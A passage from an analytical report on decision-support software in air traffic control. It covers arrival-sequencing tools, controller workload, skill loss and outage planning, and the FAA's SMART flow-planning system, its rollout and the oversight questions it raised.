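| The software chooses and sends instructions, and the controller steps in only after an alert | Software | Software | 3A |

One-click acceptance can thus count as level 1 or level 2A, depending on what the click does. The guidance is slightly unclear here, because it puts the automatic execution of a human's decision at level 2A, but a note allows some automatic action at level 1. An applicant who is in doubt should choose the higher level, so 2A is the safer classification for a click that sends something to an aircraft.

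For fully automatic instructions, the choice between 2A and 2B depends on how much authority the controller keeps. At 2A the controller monitors everything and keeps full authority. At 2B the software takes over some of that authority, and the controller and software can redistribute tasks as the traffic changes.

Most arrival managers in daily use have no EASA level because they contain no machine learning. A tool with a learned component would have a level, even if it showed the controller the same order. ORCI, the SESAR tool for timing the turn onto final approach, uses simple linear regression, but it would still have a level because the team fitted it to radar data. It would probably be at level 1A, since it predicts a gap and leaves the decision to the controller.

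A learned predictor that feeds landing times into a rule-based sequencer is harder to classify. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, assigns Level 0 to AI that analyses information with no direct contact with the user and no link to decision-making. Level 1 seems more accurate for the predictor because its errors can change the suggested order, which clearly links it to a decision, even though the controller may never see its raw output.

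The scale may soon cover more systems. EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until August 12. The draft adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), it separates symbolic systems, which draw their own inferences from stored knowledge, from traditional programs in which engineers wrote every rule. Older arrival managers would therefore probably stay outside the scale.

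A level shows who has authority but gives little idea of how busy that person will be. In its conference paper, EASA itself states that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

### Ten minutes at an approach position

Suppose an approach controller is merging two streams of arrivals for one runway on a busy evening. Landings are normally 90 seconds apart, or 150 seconds when a medium aircraft follows a heavy one. The table shows the same ten minutes twice.

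The last column assumes a display like Terminal Sequencing and Spacing, which NASA developed for the FAA to use. According to Bienert, Borade and colleagues, the display shows each aircraft's runway and place in the order, suggested speeds, whether the aircraft is early or late, and "slot markers". A slot marker is a circle on the radar screen showing where the aircraft should be now to land on time. Thipphavong, Jung and colleagues say the system is especially useful in highly congested periods, such as this one.

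| Time | Event | Without suggestions, the controller... | With suggestions, the controller... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Flight 61 (medium) and Flight 62 (heavy) enter from different directions, both about 12 minutes from landing | Compares distances, speeds and wind, and puts 61 first so that it won't need a long gap behind the heavy | Sees 61 placed fifth and 62 sixth, and checks that this makes sense |
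| 18:02 | Flight 62 is gaining on 61 | Slows 62 to 200 knots, then looks again a minute later to see if that was enough | Sees 62 ahead of its slot marker, checks the traffic behind and passes on the suggested 200 knots |
| 18:04 | Flight 63 (medium) is about to enter and will land behind the heavy | Phones the en route controller to ask for a bigger gap | Finds that the en route controller has already delayed 63 to meet its target time |
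| 18:06 | The pilot of 61 repeats an altitude wrongly | Corrects the pilot | Corrects the pilot |
| 18:07 | Flight 64 (medium), just behind 63, reports a seriously ill passenger | Moves 64 ahead of 63, gives 63 a longer path and tells the tower | Does the same, asks the sequence manager to swap the two, and ignores their slot markers and speeds until that happens |
| 18:09 | Flight 63's new path crosses that of a climbing departure | Stops 63's descent at a safe altitude | Stops 63's descent at a safe altitude |
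| 18:10 | Flight 61 is about five miles from the runway | Transfers it to the tower | Transfers it to the tower |

With or without the display, the controller issues every clearance, listens to the pilots' replies and keeps the aircraft separated. The order suggested at 18:00 does not prevent the conflict at 18:09. A typical arrival manager schedules the runway, so two aircraft can both be on time and still be heading for each other. The controller also hears about the illness on board Flight 64 by radio, and the software can take account of it only after somebody enters it.

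The planning work changes the most. The controller reads a suggested order at 18:00 and a suggested speed at 18:02 instead of working them out. But the controller also has more to monitor, because each aircraft has to be in the right place relative to its slot marker as well as to the other traffic.

The controller loses some coordination tasks and gains others. The phone call at 18:04 disappears, but a new request appears at 18:07. Some of the planning also moves to another person rather than to the software. *Evaluation of an Arrival Coordinator Position in a Terminal Metering Environment*, by Kupfer, Mercer and colleagues, describes a NASA simulation in which one person served as both traffic manager and arrival coordinator and helped adjust the arrivals plan. Such a person can take calls that would otherwise interrupt the approach controller, but the unit has to staff the position.

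The controller may also have to explain changes to the order more often. A shared time line lets the sequence manager and the en route controllers see any change to the planned order, and some of them may already have delayed aircraft to fit it. Without a shared time line, nobody else knows what order the controller had in mind, so changing it requires no explanation. A sick passenger is an obvious reason for a change, but the controller's impression that Flight 62 looked slow is harder to defend, even when it is correct.

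### Do suggestions reduce workload?

Some of the best evidence comes from *The influence of automation support on performance, workload and situation awareness* (van de Merwe, Oprins and colleagues, 2010), which evaluated the Speed And Route Advisor (SARA), a tool for managing arrivals at Amsterdam Schiphol. Dutch en route controllers had to deliver each arrival to the edge of approach airspace within two minutes of its planned time. LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, wanted to cut that margin to 30 seconds so that approach controllers would have less irregular traffic to merge and aircraft could follow quieter fixed routes.

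SARA works back from the planned landing time to the time the aircraft should enter approach airspace, then suggests a speed and a route to meet that time. The controller can pass these on in a single clearance for the whole descent, instead of a series of corrections. If three instructions take 8 seconds each, including the replies, and one combined instruction takes 12, the controller saves 12 seconds of radio time per aircraft, or eight minutes in an hour with 40 arrivals.

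The researchers tested SARA in a real-time simulation and then in an operational trial. They measured how accurately aircraft arrived, and they measured workload by how much controllers used the radio and how many entries they made in the system. Controllers met the tighter target, and neither measure of workload increased.

The controllers did a more demanding task with about the same effort, which is a good result but doesn't show that the tool makes the job easier. Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that controllers needed the support to reach the higher accuracy without extra workload, so most of the benefit went into punctuality. An air traffic organisation that kept the two-minute margin might reduce its controllers' workload, but it would have less reason to buy the tool.

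Radio calls and entries also measure action much better than they measure monitoring. A controller who silently compares ten aircraft with ten suggestions makes no calls and presses no keys. Van de Merwe and colleagues themselves note that supervising automation can be a considerable mental load even when people do fewer physical tasks. In a simulation of SARDA, a NASA tool that advises tower controllers on departures, Jung, Gupta and colleagues also collected workload ratings and assessed spare attention. These measures should better reflect the work of monitoring.

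A simple calculation shows how more monitoring can cancel out less planning. Let p be the time a controller needs to plan for one aircraft unaided, and c the time needed to check a suggestion. Let n be the number of versions the controller has to check before the order freezes, and r the share of aircraft for which the controller rejects the suggestion and makes a plan anyway. Suggestions save time if

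nc + rp < p

Suppose a controller takes 15 seconds to plan for an aircraft and four seconds to check a suggestion, and rejects one suggestion in five. If the software gives only one version, the controller spends an average of 4 + 3 = 7 seconds per aircraft, less than half the time needed without it. If the software revises the suggestion twice, the controller has to make three checks, and the average rises to 12 + 3 = 15 seconds, which saves no time. These times are invented, but they show why a stable suggestion can be more useful than a slightly better one that keeps changing.

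Controllers need some time to check suggestions unless they follow them blindly. In the MAHALO project, which tested machine learning on conflicts between cruising aircraft, controllers were reluctant to base decisions on the software's output without inspecting it, according to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*. They were more open to systems that did not add to their workload, which is hard to reconcile with inspecting every suggestion.

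Better displays can shorten each check. Rossi found that the arrival manager studied in Italy was not connected to the radar screen, so controllers had to look from one to the other to match a delay with an aircraft. The proposed design shows the delay in the aircraft's label on the radar screen, coloured by the length of the delay. The change is sensible, but only two controllers answered the questionnaire about it. It is less clear that adding explanations helps. *Flexible Air Traffic Controller Deployment with Artificial Intelligence Based Decision Support*, by Meier, Finke and colleagues, surveys research from 2020 to 2024 and reports that more transparent tools can increase trust and awareness but also mental load.

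Prediction errors add work of another kind. *Influences of Uncertainties and Traffic Scenario Difficulties in a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* describes a simulation in which retired controllers had to deliver arrivals within 25 seconds of their scheduled times, using decision support tools. The results suggest that errors in the predicted flight paths affected both safety and how well the schedule worked. When a prediction is wrong, the controller has to correct the suggestion while keeping aircraft apart.

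Overall, the evidence supports the claim that a good tool can help controllers meet a tighter schedule without a measurable increase in workload. The evidence that such a tool reduces workload is much weaker, and the small TU Delft experiment does not support that claim. Research on newer AI tools adds little so far, since only four of the 52 papers in Meier and colleagues' survey dealt with separation and sequencing on approach.

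The FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* predicts that a "SMART, strategic and proactive" airspace design will reduce controllers' workload, stress and fatigue, but gives no measurements. If "SMART" refers to the flow system of that name, any relief for controllers would be indirect, because the system's users are traffic managers (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*).

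### Losing the picture

Controllers often talk about having "the picture", a mental model of where each aircraft is and where it is going. Psychologists call this situation awareness, which includes noticing what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A controller who works out that Flight 61 should land before Flight 62 has to do all three, but one who reads the order from a screen can skip much of the understanding and anticipating.

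Van de Merwe and colleagues give several reasons why people who only monitor lose awareness. They trust the equipment and become less alert. People also take in less when they watch information than when they have to use it. And if a system gives no feedback, they can't tell whether their own actions are working. All of this makes it harder to notice that the software has gone wrong and to take over when it does. (Following a suggestion without enough checking, known as automation bias, is a related problem.)

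The trials of SARA found signs that the tool did not fit the way controllers worked. Controllers built their picture of the traffic from distances, while the tool used times, so they had to change how they put aircraft in order and solved conflicts. Its advice could also clash with a plan they already had. Van de Merwe and colleagues thought controllers could lose their "feeling of control" and eventually their awareness of the traffic.

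Controllers also improved a lot after only a few sessions, so at least part of the difficulty was probably unfamiliarity. Practice should help them get used to thinking in times. It is less likely to keep them alert, and could even make them less so, because people have less reason to check a tool that has been right for months.

Automation can also improve awareness. The software combines information that a person would find hard to put together, such as the wind at several altitudes. In the ten-minute example, a controller who doesn't have to work out the order at 18:00 also has more time to look for departures that might conflict with an arrival, although that time may instead go to handling more aircraft.

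A common recommendation is to keep controllers active, especially while they are responsible for safety. For example, a controller could choose an order before looking at the suggestion. This would help the controller keep a mental picture of the traffic and provide an independent check. But with the times used above, it would take at least 15 + 4 = 19 seconds per aircraft, which is longer than working without the tool. A unit could reasonably do this in light traffic, to keep controllers in practice, and rely more on the suggestions at busy times, but controllers would then be most passive when there is the least room to recover from a mistake.

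### Losing the skill

Skill can decline even if a controller stays alert. According to the FAA, US controllers spent an average of 4.0 hours of each eight-hour shift directing traffic in 2025. At that rate, a controller who works 200 shifts a year directs traffic for about 800 hours. If a sequencing tool is available 99.5 percent of the time, the controller works without it for only four of those hours, when traffic may well be light.

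The skills affected are among the hardest to learn. Research on everyone who trained at LVNL between 2003 and 2006 found that the two main reasons for failing were poor assessment of traffic and poor workload management. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite this as a reason to make the work less complex. A sequencing tool would do that, but it would also give controllers less practice at judging traffic themselves.

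An experienced controller who starts using a tool can fall back on years of unaided work, but one who trained with it from the first day may never have learned to build a dense landing sequence without it. This gap in skill could stay hidden for a decade or more, until most of the controllers who trained without the tool have retired.

There is little direct evidence of such skill loss among controllers. Van de Merwe and colleagues list it as a risk, but a trial that lasts a few sessions can't measure a loss that takes years. Controllers at the European units that might accept fewer aircraft during an arrival manager outage may have lost some skill, or the units may just be following a good plan.

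Testing controllers in a simulator without the tool, before it arrives and every year afterwards, would give a much better answer. It would also give them the practice they no longer get at work.

### When the tool stops

The loss of skill matters most if an airport schedules as much traffic as the tool allows. Suppose controllers can land 40 aircraft an hour with the tool and 35 without it. This 14 percent difference is close to the 13 percent improvement reported for the American spacing tool in the 1990s. Each arrival spends 15 minutes in approach airspace, so at 40 landings an hour there are normally ten aircraft there at a time.

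At 18:00 the tool fails. The average gap between landings has to grow from 90 seconds to about 103, so the second aircraft in line has to lose 13 seconds, the third 26, and the tenth almost two minutes. The first few are too close to the runway to lose much time, so the controller may have to send one of them around or delay the others more. The controller has to do this in the first few minutes, while also rebuilding a mental picture of the traffic that the tool had partly replaced.

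The number of aircraft then starts to grow. Flow managers can immediately hold flights on the ground, but the nearer flights are already in the air, so suppose arrivals take 45 minutes to fall. Until then, 40 aircraft an hour enter approach airspace and 35 land. If the controllers can safely handle 12 aircraft at a time without the tool, they reach that limit after 24 minutes.

After 45 minutes there would be almost 14 aircraft, so en route controllers would have to keep about two in holding patterns outside. A flight arriving then would need about 24 minutes to land instead of 15. If flow managers cut arrivals to 30 an hour from that point, the number would return to ten after another 45 minutes.

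None of this needs to be dangerous. The controllers have somewhere to put the extra aircraft if the en route controllers know within about 20 minutes that they will have to hold some. A unit that has practised the procedure should manage this, but one that first discusses it during the outage could easily use up the 20 minutes.

The airport could also schedule less traffic. At 37 arrivals an hour, there would be just over nine aircraft in approach airspace when the tool failed and almost 11 after 45 minutes, which is within the limit. But the airport would give up three landings in every busy hour to prepare for a rare event. Scheduling 40 is defensible if outages are rare and the holding plan is reliable, but much harder to defend if nobody has tested whether controllers can still land 35 an hour without the tool, since that number may date from before they had it.

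Spacing markers create a different problem because they can change which gaps count as safe. In the Heathrow example, a medium aircraft could fly 4.2 nautical miles behind a heavy one instead of 5. If the markers disappear and the distance rule applies again, that pair is 0.8 miles too close, even though both aircraft were flown correctly. Slowing the second aircraft by 20 knots would take about two and a half minutes to restore the required gap, and it would fly roughly another four miles in that time. The unit needs to decide in advance whether such pairs may continue or have to go around.

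### Training and staffing

A shortage of controllers makes software that helps them more attractive but leaves them less time to learn it. The size of the American shortage is in dispute. According to the FAA, about 11,000 certified controllers were working in April 2026 and another 4,000 were in training, including about 1,000 certified elsewhere. That month Shepardson (2026), in *FAA proposes to hire 2,300 air traffic controllers in budget request*, reported a gap of about 3,500 certified controllers. In May the FAA cut its target from 14,633 to 12,563 (AIN, *FAA Cuts 2,000 from Certified Controller Goal in 2026 Hiring Plan*, 2026), which leaves a gap of about 1,600.

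Most of that improvement comes from a different calculation. The FAA now plans for 1.87 controllers where it used to plan for 2.14 to allow for leave, training and other absences. If the target is proportional to this factor, the change explains about 1,850 of the 2,070 jobs removed from the target. The FAA says the new factor more accurately reflects when controllers are available. FLYING reports that the controllers' union, NATCA, had no say in the plan and disputes the model behind it.

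Whichever target is right, controllers on shift are short of time. Shepardson reported that many were working mandatory overtime and six-day weeks. The FAA acknowledges that recent overtime far exceeds reasonable use and that chronic overtime leads to fatigue and burnout. The shortage will also last. The agency plans to hire 6,900 trainees in the three years to September 2028, but it expects only about 11,300 certified controllers by then because training takes two to three years and many people leave.

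A sequencing tool does not directly reduce the number of controllers needed, because each open position still needs a person to give clearances. It might let one controller handle two combined positions a little longer before a colleague has to take over one of them. This would help a short-staffed unit but make a tool outage worse, because one person would then have traffic that normally requires two. The unit may also need a sequence manager to look after the plan.

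The FAA expects more from software that schedules controllers than from software that schedules aircraft. Local managers now draw up shifts by hand. The agency thinks better tools could raise the time each controller spends directing traffic from about four hours per shift to more than five, which would be enough to meet its staffing targets. Controllers could otherwise spend some of that extra hour practising with a new display, so the two plans may need the same time.

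A facility with 40 controllers who each work five shifts a week has 200 shifts a week. If each controller needs three shifts of training on a new tool, the training takes 120 shifts. Spread over eight weeks, that is 15 shifts a week, or 7.5 percent of the total. A well-staffed facility could absorb this. One that already depends on six-day weeks would have to add overtime, accept less traffic or shorten the training. Shortening the training is the easiest option, and the one outsiders are least likely to notice until the tool fails or gives bad advice.

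Annual practice without the tool, at two half-day simulator sessions per controller, would take another 40 shifts a year. The FAA calls training capacity the main limit on the growth of its workforce, so experienced controllers might have to compete with trainees for simulators and instructors. Van de Merwe and colleagues recommended introducing SARA gradually, which fits the strong learning effect they found, but controllers would then have to work with both methods for longer.

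European researchers hope that better tools will let controllers work in more places. In Europe, a controller's licence covers specific sectors or airports, and Meier and colleagues note that qualifying for another can take several months, even during a staff shortage. Software that suggests how to handle particular flights could help controllers work in less familiar airspace while following local procedures. The idea is most developed for cruising traffic, and the survey found no research that directly addressed AI support for this in control towers.

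This is probably the strongest staffing argument for such tools, but it also makes the fallback problem harder. A controller who has worked at one airport for ten years knows roughly how to space arrivals there in a strong wind. A visiting controller who relies on the software for that knowledge has no local experience to fall back on when the tool stops. A unit that uses visiting controllers this way would need a lower traffic limit for them during an outage, or a local colleague close enough to take over.

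## Advice on traffic flow: the FAA's SMART system

SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, is the FAA's new software for planning traffic across the country. It predicts where too many flights will need the same airspace or airport, and recommends other routes and times, mostly before the flights take off. Traffic managers use it, so it affects controllers mainly by changing which aircraft enter their sectors and when.

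SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, as Ryan reported in November 2026. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls it a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. Airlines and the FAA often plan from different data, and may not notice a problem until the flights involved are at the gate, taxiing or already in the air. SMART is supposed to give them all the same forecast early enough to agree on a change.

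The FAA calls such a problem a "conflict", which can be misleading because controllers use that word when two aircraft may get too close. In the FAA's descriptions of SMART, it mostly means that more flights are planned for an airport or a piece of airspace than it can handle. Such a conflict usually causes delays if nobody resolves it in advance.

### Counting flights instead of ordering them

Systems that advise on traffic flow generally start by comparing demand with capacity. They predict each flight's path, count the flights expected in each sector in each period, and flag any period when the count is too high. The FAA describes SMART's method only in general terms, so it is unclear how much the method relies on machine learning.

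Suppose 20 flights each have an 80 percent chance of being in a certain sector during a certain 15 minutes, and its controllers can handle 18. The expected number is 16, and the chance that 19 or 20 turn up is about 7 percent. A manager who reroutes two flights removes that risk completely but may lengthen two journeys for nothing. (The 7 percent assumes that the flights' delays are independent. In a storm, one closed route can delay many flights at once, so the real risk may be much higher.)

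SMART works mainly before departure, when landing times are still too uncertain for it to set the landing order at a runway. Prediction errors partly cancel out when counting the flights in a sector, but they don't cancel out when putting flights in order. If one flight is five minutes late and another is five minutes early, the sector may still have 16 flights even though the two have swapped places.

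Ars Technica's report, in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), lists determining "the best order of arrivals" among SMART's purposes. This most likely means spreading arrivals over the day, so that an airport that can land 40 aircraft in an hour does not get 48. Time Based Flow Management, the FAA's metering program, would still set a time for each of the 40 as it approached. Controllers at the Washington en route center already had that program for scheduling departures, according to the FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*.

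SMART's planned first use also suggests that it is not a runway tool. Flying's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reported that it would start with en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, far higher than any final approach. Officials also hoped to predict airspace conditions up to six months ahead. This is plausible for schedules, because airlines plan flights months in advance and software can find an hour with too many arrivals. But nobody can forecast a thunderstorm on a particular afternoon that far ahead, so such early predictions can only use typical weather for the season.

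### From the software to the cockpit

Flight 88 is an invented flight from Chicago to Reagan National, due to leave at 15:00 and normally 100 minutes long. At 12:30, SMART predicts that storms will narrow the usual route into Washington and delay flights on it by 20 minutes. It recommends a more southerly route that takes 110 minutes. In Ryan's account of the process, the recommendation then goes through three groups of FAA staff before it can affect the flight:

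1. **FAA specialists in Washington** analyse SMART's output and forward recommendations. They might drop this one if a newer forecast shows the storms moving south.
2. **The national command center** in Warrenton, Virginia, receives the recommendation and sends it to the facilities concerned. It also manages ground delay programs, so its staff can check whether Flight 88 already has a delay that would let it miss the storms.
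3. **Local management** at each facility decides whether to adopt the recommendation. A center without enough controllers for its southern sectors would have a good reason to refuse.

After that, the normal procedures for a route change apply. The airline's dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground, checks the fuel for the longer route, and a controller clears the crew to fly it. If Flight 88 is already in the air, a controller has to change its clearance by radio.

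If each of these steps takes ten minutes, the crew gets the new route at about 13:10, almost two hours before departure. For flow advice, this delay does little harm, and the steps give several people a chance to spot a mistake. An approach controller deciding whether to turn an aircraft in the next 20 seconds could not use advice that took this long to arrive.

### Who can refuse a recommendation

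News reports disagree about who makes the final decision on whether to accept a recommendation. According to the Ars Technica report on Slashdot, local air traffic controllers decide. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026), a news summary, also says that controllers make the final decision. Ryan writes that local management decides, although Ryan and Ars Technica both link to the same page of FAA statements.

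The FAA's fact sheet and contract announcement do not make clear whether controllers have a say over which routes the facility adopts. In the fact sheet, the FAA states that controllers "remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated", but they could have that duty without any say over the routes.

Ryan's version is probably right about who adopts a recommendation. It describes the whole chain, and it fits how other flow measures work, since controllers carry out a ground delay program without deciding whether to have one. A group of lawmakers also assumed that managers accept recommendations. In an October letter to the FAA, which Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, they asked whether controllers and traffic specialists could still override recommendations "after local facility leadership has accepted them".

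| Who | What they can turn down | How clear this is |
|---|---|---|
| FAA specialists | A recommendation, before it leaves their office | Clear, because the FAA makes them responsible for validating it |
| Command center | A recommendation that clashes with other national measures | Likely, given its role |
| Local management | A recommendation for its own facility | Probable, although reports differ |
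| Controller | A clearance that would put aircraft too close together | Clear for safety, unclear if the plan is merely a poor one |
| Airline | A proposed route | Unclear, since airlines were still asking about it days before the launch |
| Pilot | A clearance that would endanger the aircraft | Clear under FAA rules |

A controller who expects the southern route to cause a loss of separation must therefore do something else, even if the manager has accepted it. A controller who only thinks the route will waste time may only be able to ask the manager to reconsider. Controllers have the final say over each clearance, but it would be misleading to say they have it over the whole system.

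### From contract to national use

SMART began as a little-publicised project that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, led personally. The Air Current reported that Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence were competing for it. Air Space Intelligence won, and the FAA announced the contract in June 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 22, 2026 | The FAA announces the contract with Air Space Intelligence |
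| September 21 | SMART enters use around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington |
| October 9 | Lawmakers ask the FAA to pause it |
| Before November 10 | The FAA extends it to the Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami centers |
| November 10 | The FAA announces its expansion to all 22 en route centers |
| November 13 | A communications failure leads to a nationwide ground stop |
| November 24 | House Democrats ask for proof that the FAA validated the system |

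The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years, or about $73 million a year. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), it covers both SMART and Flow Management Data and Services, the command center's new main system, which estimates traffic and capacity across the country. SMART is an addition to that system. News reports that call SMART an $875 million tool therefore overstate its cost.

The FAA expanded SMART nationwide earlier than the lawmakers expected. They understood that the Washington launch on September 21 would begin a 90-day evaluation, ending December 20, with wider use to follow. The FAA expanded it on day 50. Fifty days may have been enough, particularly for a tool whose advice people can ignore, but to show this, the FAA would need to publish the standard SMART had to meet and its results against that standard.

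### What 180 rerouted flights show

By November 10, SMART had contributed to new routes for 180 flights, according to FAA figures that Ryan reported. These flights were on average 10 minutes shorter and burned just under 80 gallons less fuel. Over 50 days, that is 3.6 flights a day and a total saving of 30 hours of flying and about 14,400 gallons, which is small for some of the country's busiest airspace. By comparison, renegotiated take-off times, one feature of a trial at Charlotte airport, saved about eight minutes each on roughly four flights a day.

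A slow start is not a serious criticism of a new system, and national use could greatly increase the benefit. If a minute of delay costs an airline $100, SMART would have to save ten minutes on about 200 flights a day to cover the whole contract, which is only one in 225 of the flights that FAA controllers handle. But if all 22 centers matched the first 50 days in Washington, the total would be about 80 flights a day, so the FAA needs better results as well as wider use.

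The size of the saving also depends on what the FAA compared the flights with. Flight 88's southern route takes ten minutes longer than the normal route, but saves ten minutes compared with waiting out a 20-minute delay. If the storms weaken and the delay never happens, the airline has lost ten minutes, although a calculation based on the forecast would still show a saving. If an experienced traffic manager would have chosen the southern route anyway, SMART has saved nothing. The published summary does not show which comparison the FAA used.

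Rerouting some flights could also delay others. If Flight 88 saves ten minutes by joining a busy southern route but delays five aircraft there by two minutes each, the total saving is zero. A fair measure would therefore include all flights in the affected airspace.

The figures would mean more if the FAA also published how many recommendations SMART made and how many of them managers refused. If it recommended new routes for 200 flights, managers accepted nine in ten. If it recommended 2,000, they accepted fewer than one in ten, and the average saving reflects only the advice they liked best. A high acceptance rate could mean that the advice was good or that managers hardly checked it. The 180 flights could also come from a few decisions on stormy afternoons, because one recommendation can cover many aircraft.

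The FAA could test SMART simply by having traffic managers write down their plans before seeing its advice. The agency could then compare the managers' plans and SMART's with what happened, including on days when managers rejected the advice. This would be far more informative than more examples of successful reroutes. One of the agency's few specific examples is a cargo flight to Dallas-Fort Worth that got a shorter route, but The Dallas Morning News noted that the FAA had not identified the flight.

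### The case for SMART

The FAA's best argument for SMART is that its current planning is poor. In the contract announcement, the FAA said staff often need numerous screens and spreadsheets to find weather, capacity and other data. It also said the current system reacts to bottlenecks instead of predicting them and leaves large amounts of available airspace unused. Bedford said professionals "knowingly manage thousands of scheduling conflicts" every day, which become delays. Software that combines this information could be useful even if managers rejected most of its recommendations.

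Officials also argue that better planning would help controllers. If a sector is going to be short-staffed at 17:00, moving some flights at 14:00 is much better than leaving one controller to handle them all. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* reports that Bedford and Senator Ted Budd supported SMART at a Senate hearing as a way to relieve controllers' stress. This is a reasonable expectation, but 3.6 reroutes a day are too few to have relieved many controllers. A more efficient system might also lead airlines to schedule more flights, which would offset some of the relief.

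Alaska Airlines has used Air Space Intelligence's Flyways software since 2021 to suggest routes to dispatchers, who still make the decision. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), the airline credited Flyways with cutting its fuel use by about a million gallons a year and its flying time by tens of thousands of hours.

Those two figures do not match well. The FAA's results for SMART imply 480 gallons of fuel saved per hour saved, so a million gallons corresponds to about 2,100 hours. The hours figure may be a total since 2021, but even five years of fuel savings would correspond to only about 10,000 hours. The fuel figure is probably more reliable, because airlines track fuel closely.

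Flyways also solves an easier problem than SMART. A dispatcher looks for a good route for one airline's flight and can largely treat the other traffic as given, while the FAA has to consider what happens when everyone gets advice. A gap between two storms that can take ten aircraft in 15 minutes is a good suggestion for one flight, but not if 30 flights get it at the same time. NPR's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that sceptics doubt that the technology can scale up in this way. But the FAA can coordinate all the flights, which no single airline can do.

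Bret Peyton, who manages network operations control at Alaska Airlines, says the airline's dispatchers were sceptical too, but changed their minds fairly quickly once they saw results. The FAA's traffic managers may do the same if they can see what happened to the flights they rerouted. Controllers are less likely to see the benefit, because a reroute that saves ten minutes over a whole flight may just look like extra traffic in their sector.

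### The airlines' mixed response

Airlines for America, which represents large US airlines, supported SMART when the FAA announced the contract. Its chief executive, Chris Sununu, called the program "an encouraging step forward" and said airlines were coordinating closely with the agency. The statement appeared in the FAA's own press release, so it is weak evidence of what airlines thought of the details.

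By September, airlines were much less comfortable. Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, describes airlines that could not get answers to basic questions days before the launch, including whether they could opt out. An airline that can decline a route can protect a tight connection or avoid carrying extra fuel, but if many airlines decline, the FAA's plan for the rest may stop working.

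The confusion eased after officials told the airlines about a more modest rollout, according to an excerpt from the same Politico article that LampLighter (2026) reposted in *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool*. This suggests that the airlines objected less to flow advice than to not knowing what the FAA would do with it.

### The controllers' union and the lawmakers

In April 2026, Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union NATCA, welcomed the prospect of a system that would reduce the burden on controllers and called new technology a "force multiplier", according to Michigan Public (2026). But by November, the union was complaining that the FAA had not consulted it on SMART's design, testing or implementation, BigGo Finance reported.

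The union can want better tools and still object to how the FAA introduced this one. Controllers have to handle the traffic that results from SMART's advice, though the FAA could reply that the system is for traffic managers and that controllers don't need to use it. Controllers may know, for example, that a route that appears to have spare capacity crosses a stream of climbing departures every evening. If the FAA finds this out only after adopting the route, it loses some of the benefit of planning early.

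More than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA on October 9 to pause SMART and answer a long list of questions by October 19. They had heard from several sources that frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They asked whether the agency had completed a formal safety assessment, whether it had skipped any steps to meet the launch date, and how SMART performed in severe weather or with faulty data. They also asked whether the Transportation Department had classed SMART as "high-impact" AI, which would trigger federal testing and training requirements.

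The letter also mentions the collision near Reagan National and recent cybersecurity incidents involving AI. These make the lawmakers' concern understandable, but they are weaker arguments against SMART, which does not separate aircraft or send instructions to pilots. The questions about training and records are stronger. The lawmakers asked how the FAA tracks which recommendations people accept or override, and whether it records them in its national traffic log. Without these records, the agency could not work out how often people override SMART's recommendations or learn much from the system's mistakes.

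House Democrats also requested an audit in October. After the national expansion, 24 of them wrote again on November 24, led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, quotes their complaint that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" proving that the FAA had properly validated the system. They asked what data the agency had used to validate SMART and how it would keep traffic moving if the system failed. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout.

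If those reports are true, they are a serious problem for a system that relies on people to reject bad advice. A specialist who expects trouble for questioning the schedule may also hesitate to reject the system's recommendations. However, the letter refers only to possible retaliation, and the claim remains unproven.

The lawmakers asked for a reply by November 30. It is unclear whether the FAA replied. Its November 10 announcement of the expansion did not address the earlier questions about testing and training.

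### The ground stop of November 13

Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped departures across the country. According to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the agency ordered the stop as a precaution after a technical problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The problem affected communications at several en route centers. America 2.0's *FAA Outage* (2026), a page that tracked the event, reported that controllers described losing radio frequencies and the automation that helps them hand aircraft to one another. Flights resumed after more than four hours.

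The FAA ruled out SMART as the cause of the nationwide ground stop because SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Some commentators had quickly blamed it, mainly because of the timing. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that officials instead found problems with ageing equipment. A faulty SMART recommendation could not switch off a radio, and several people would have to miss the error before it affected a flight.

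This argument is convincing about SMART's advice but slightly less complete about its data. SMART takes in about 200 streams of information, and software can overload a network by requesting data even if it sends nothing back. There is no evidence that this happened. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop* (CBS News, 2026) cites sources who said that an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had caused a reboot, a crash and the outage. Such an update would explain the lost communications much better than a planning tool would. A full technical report could settle the question by listing what changed on the network that day.

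The ground stop was also a chance to test the FAA's claim that SMART speeds up recovery from disruption. After four hours without departures, thousands of flights needed new times, and many would have competed for the same airports that evening. The FAA could compare that recovery with the one after the nationwide stop of January 2023, but it would have to allow for the earlier stop lasting only about 90 minutes.

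## The right to reject a suggestion, and when it is real

The usual case for giving controllers software suggestions runs as follows:

1. The software only suggests.
2. The controller may reject any suggestion.
3. The controller will notice the bad ones.
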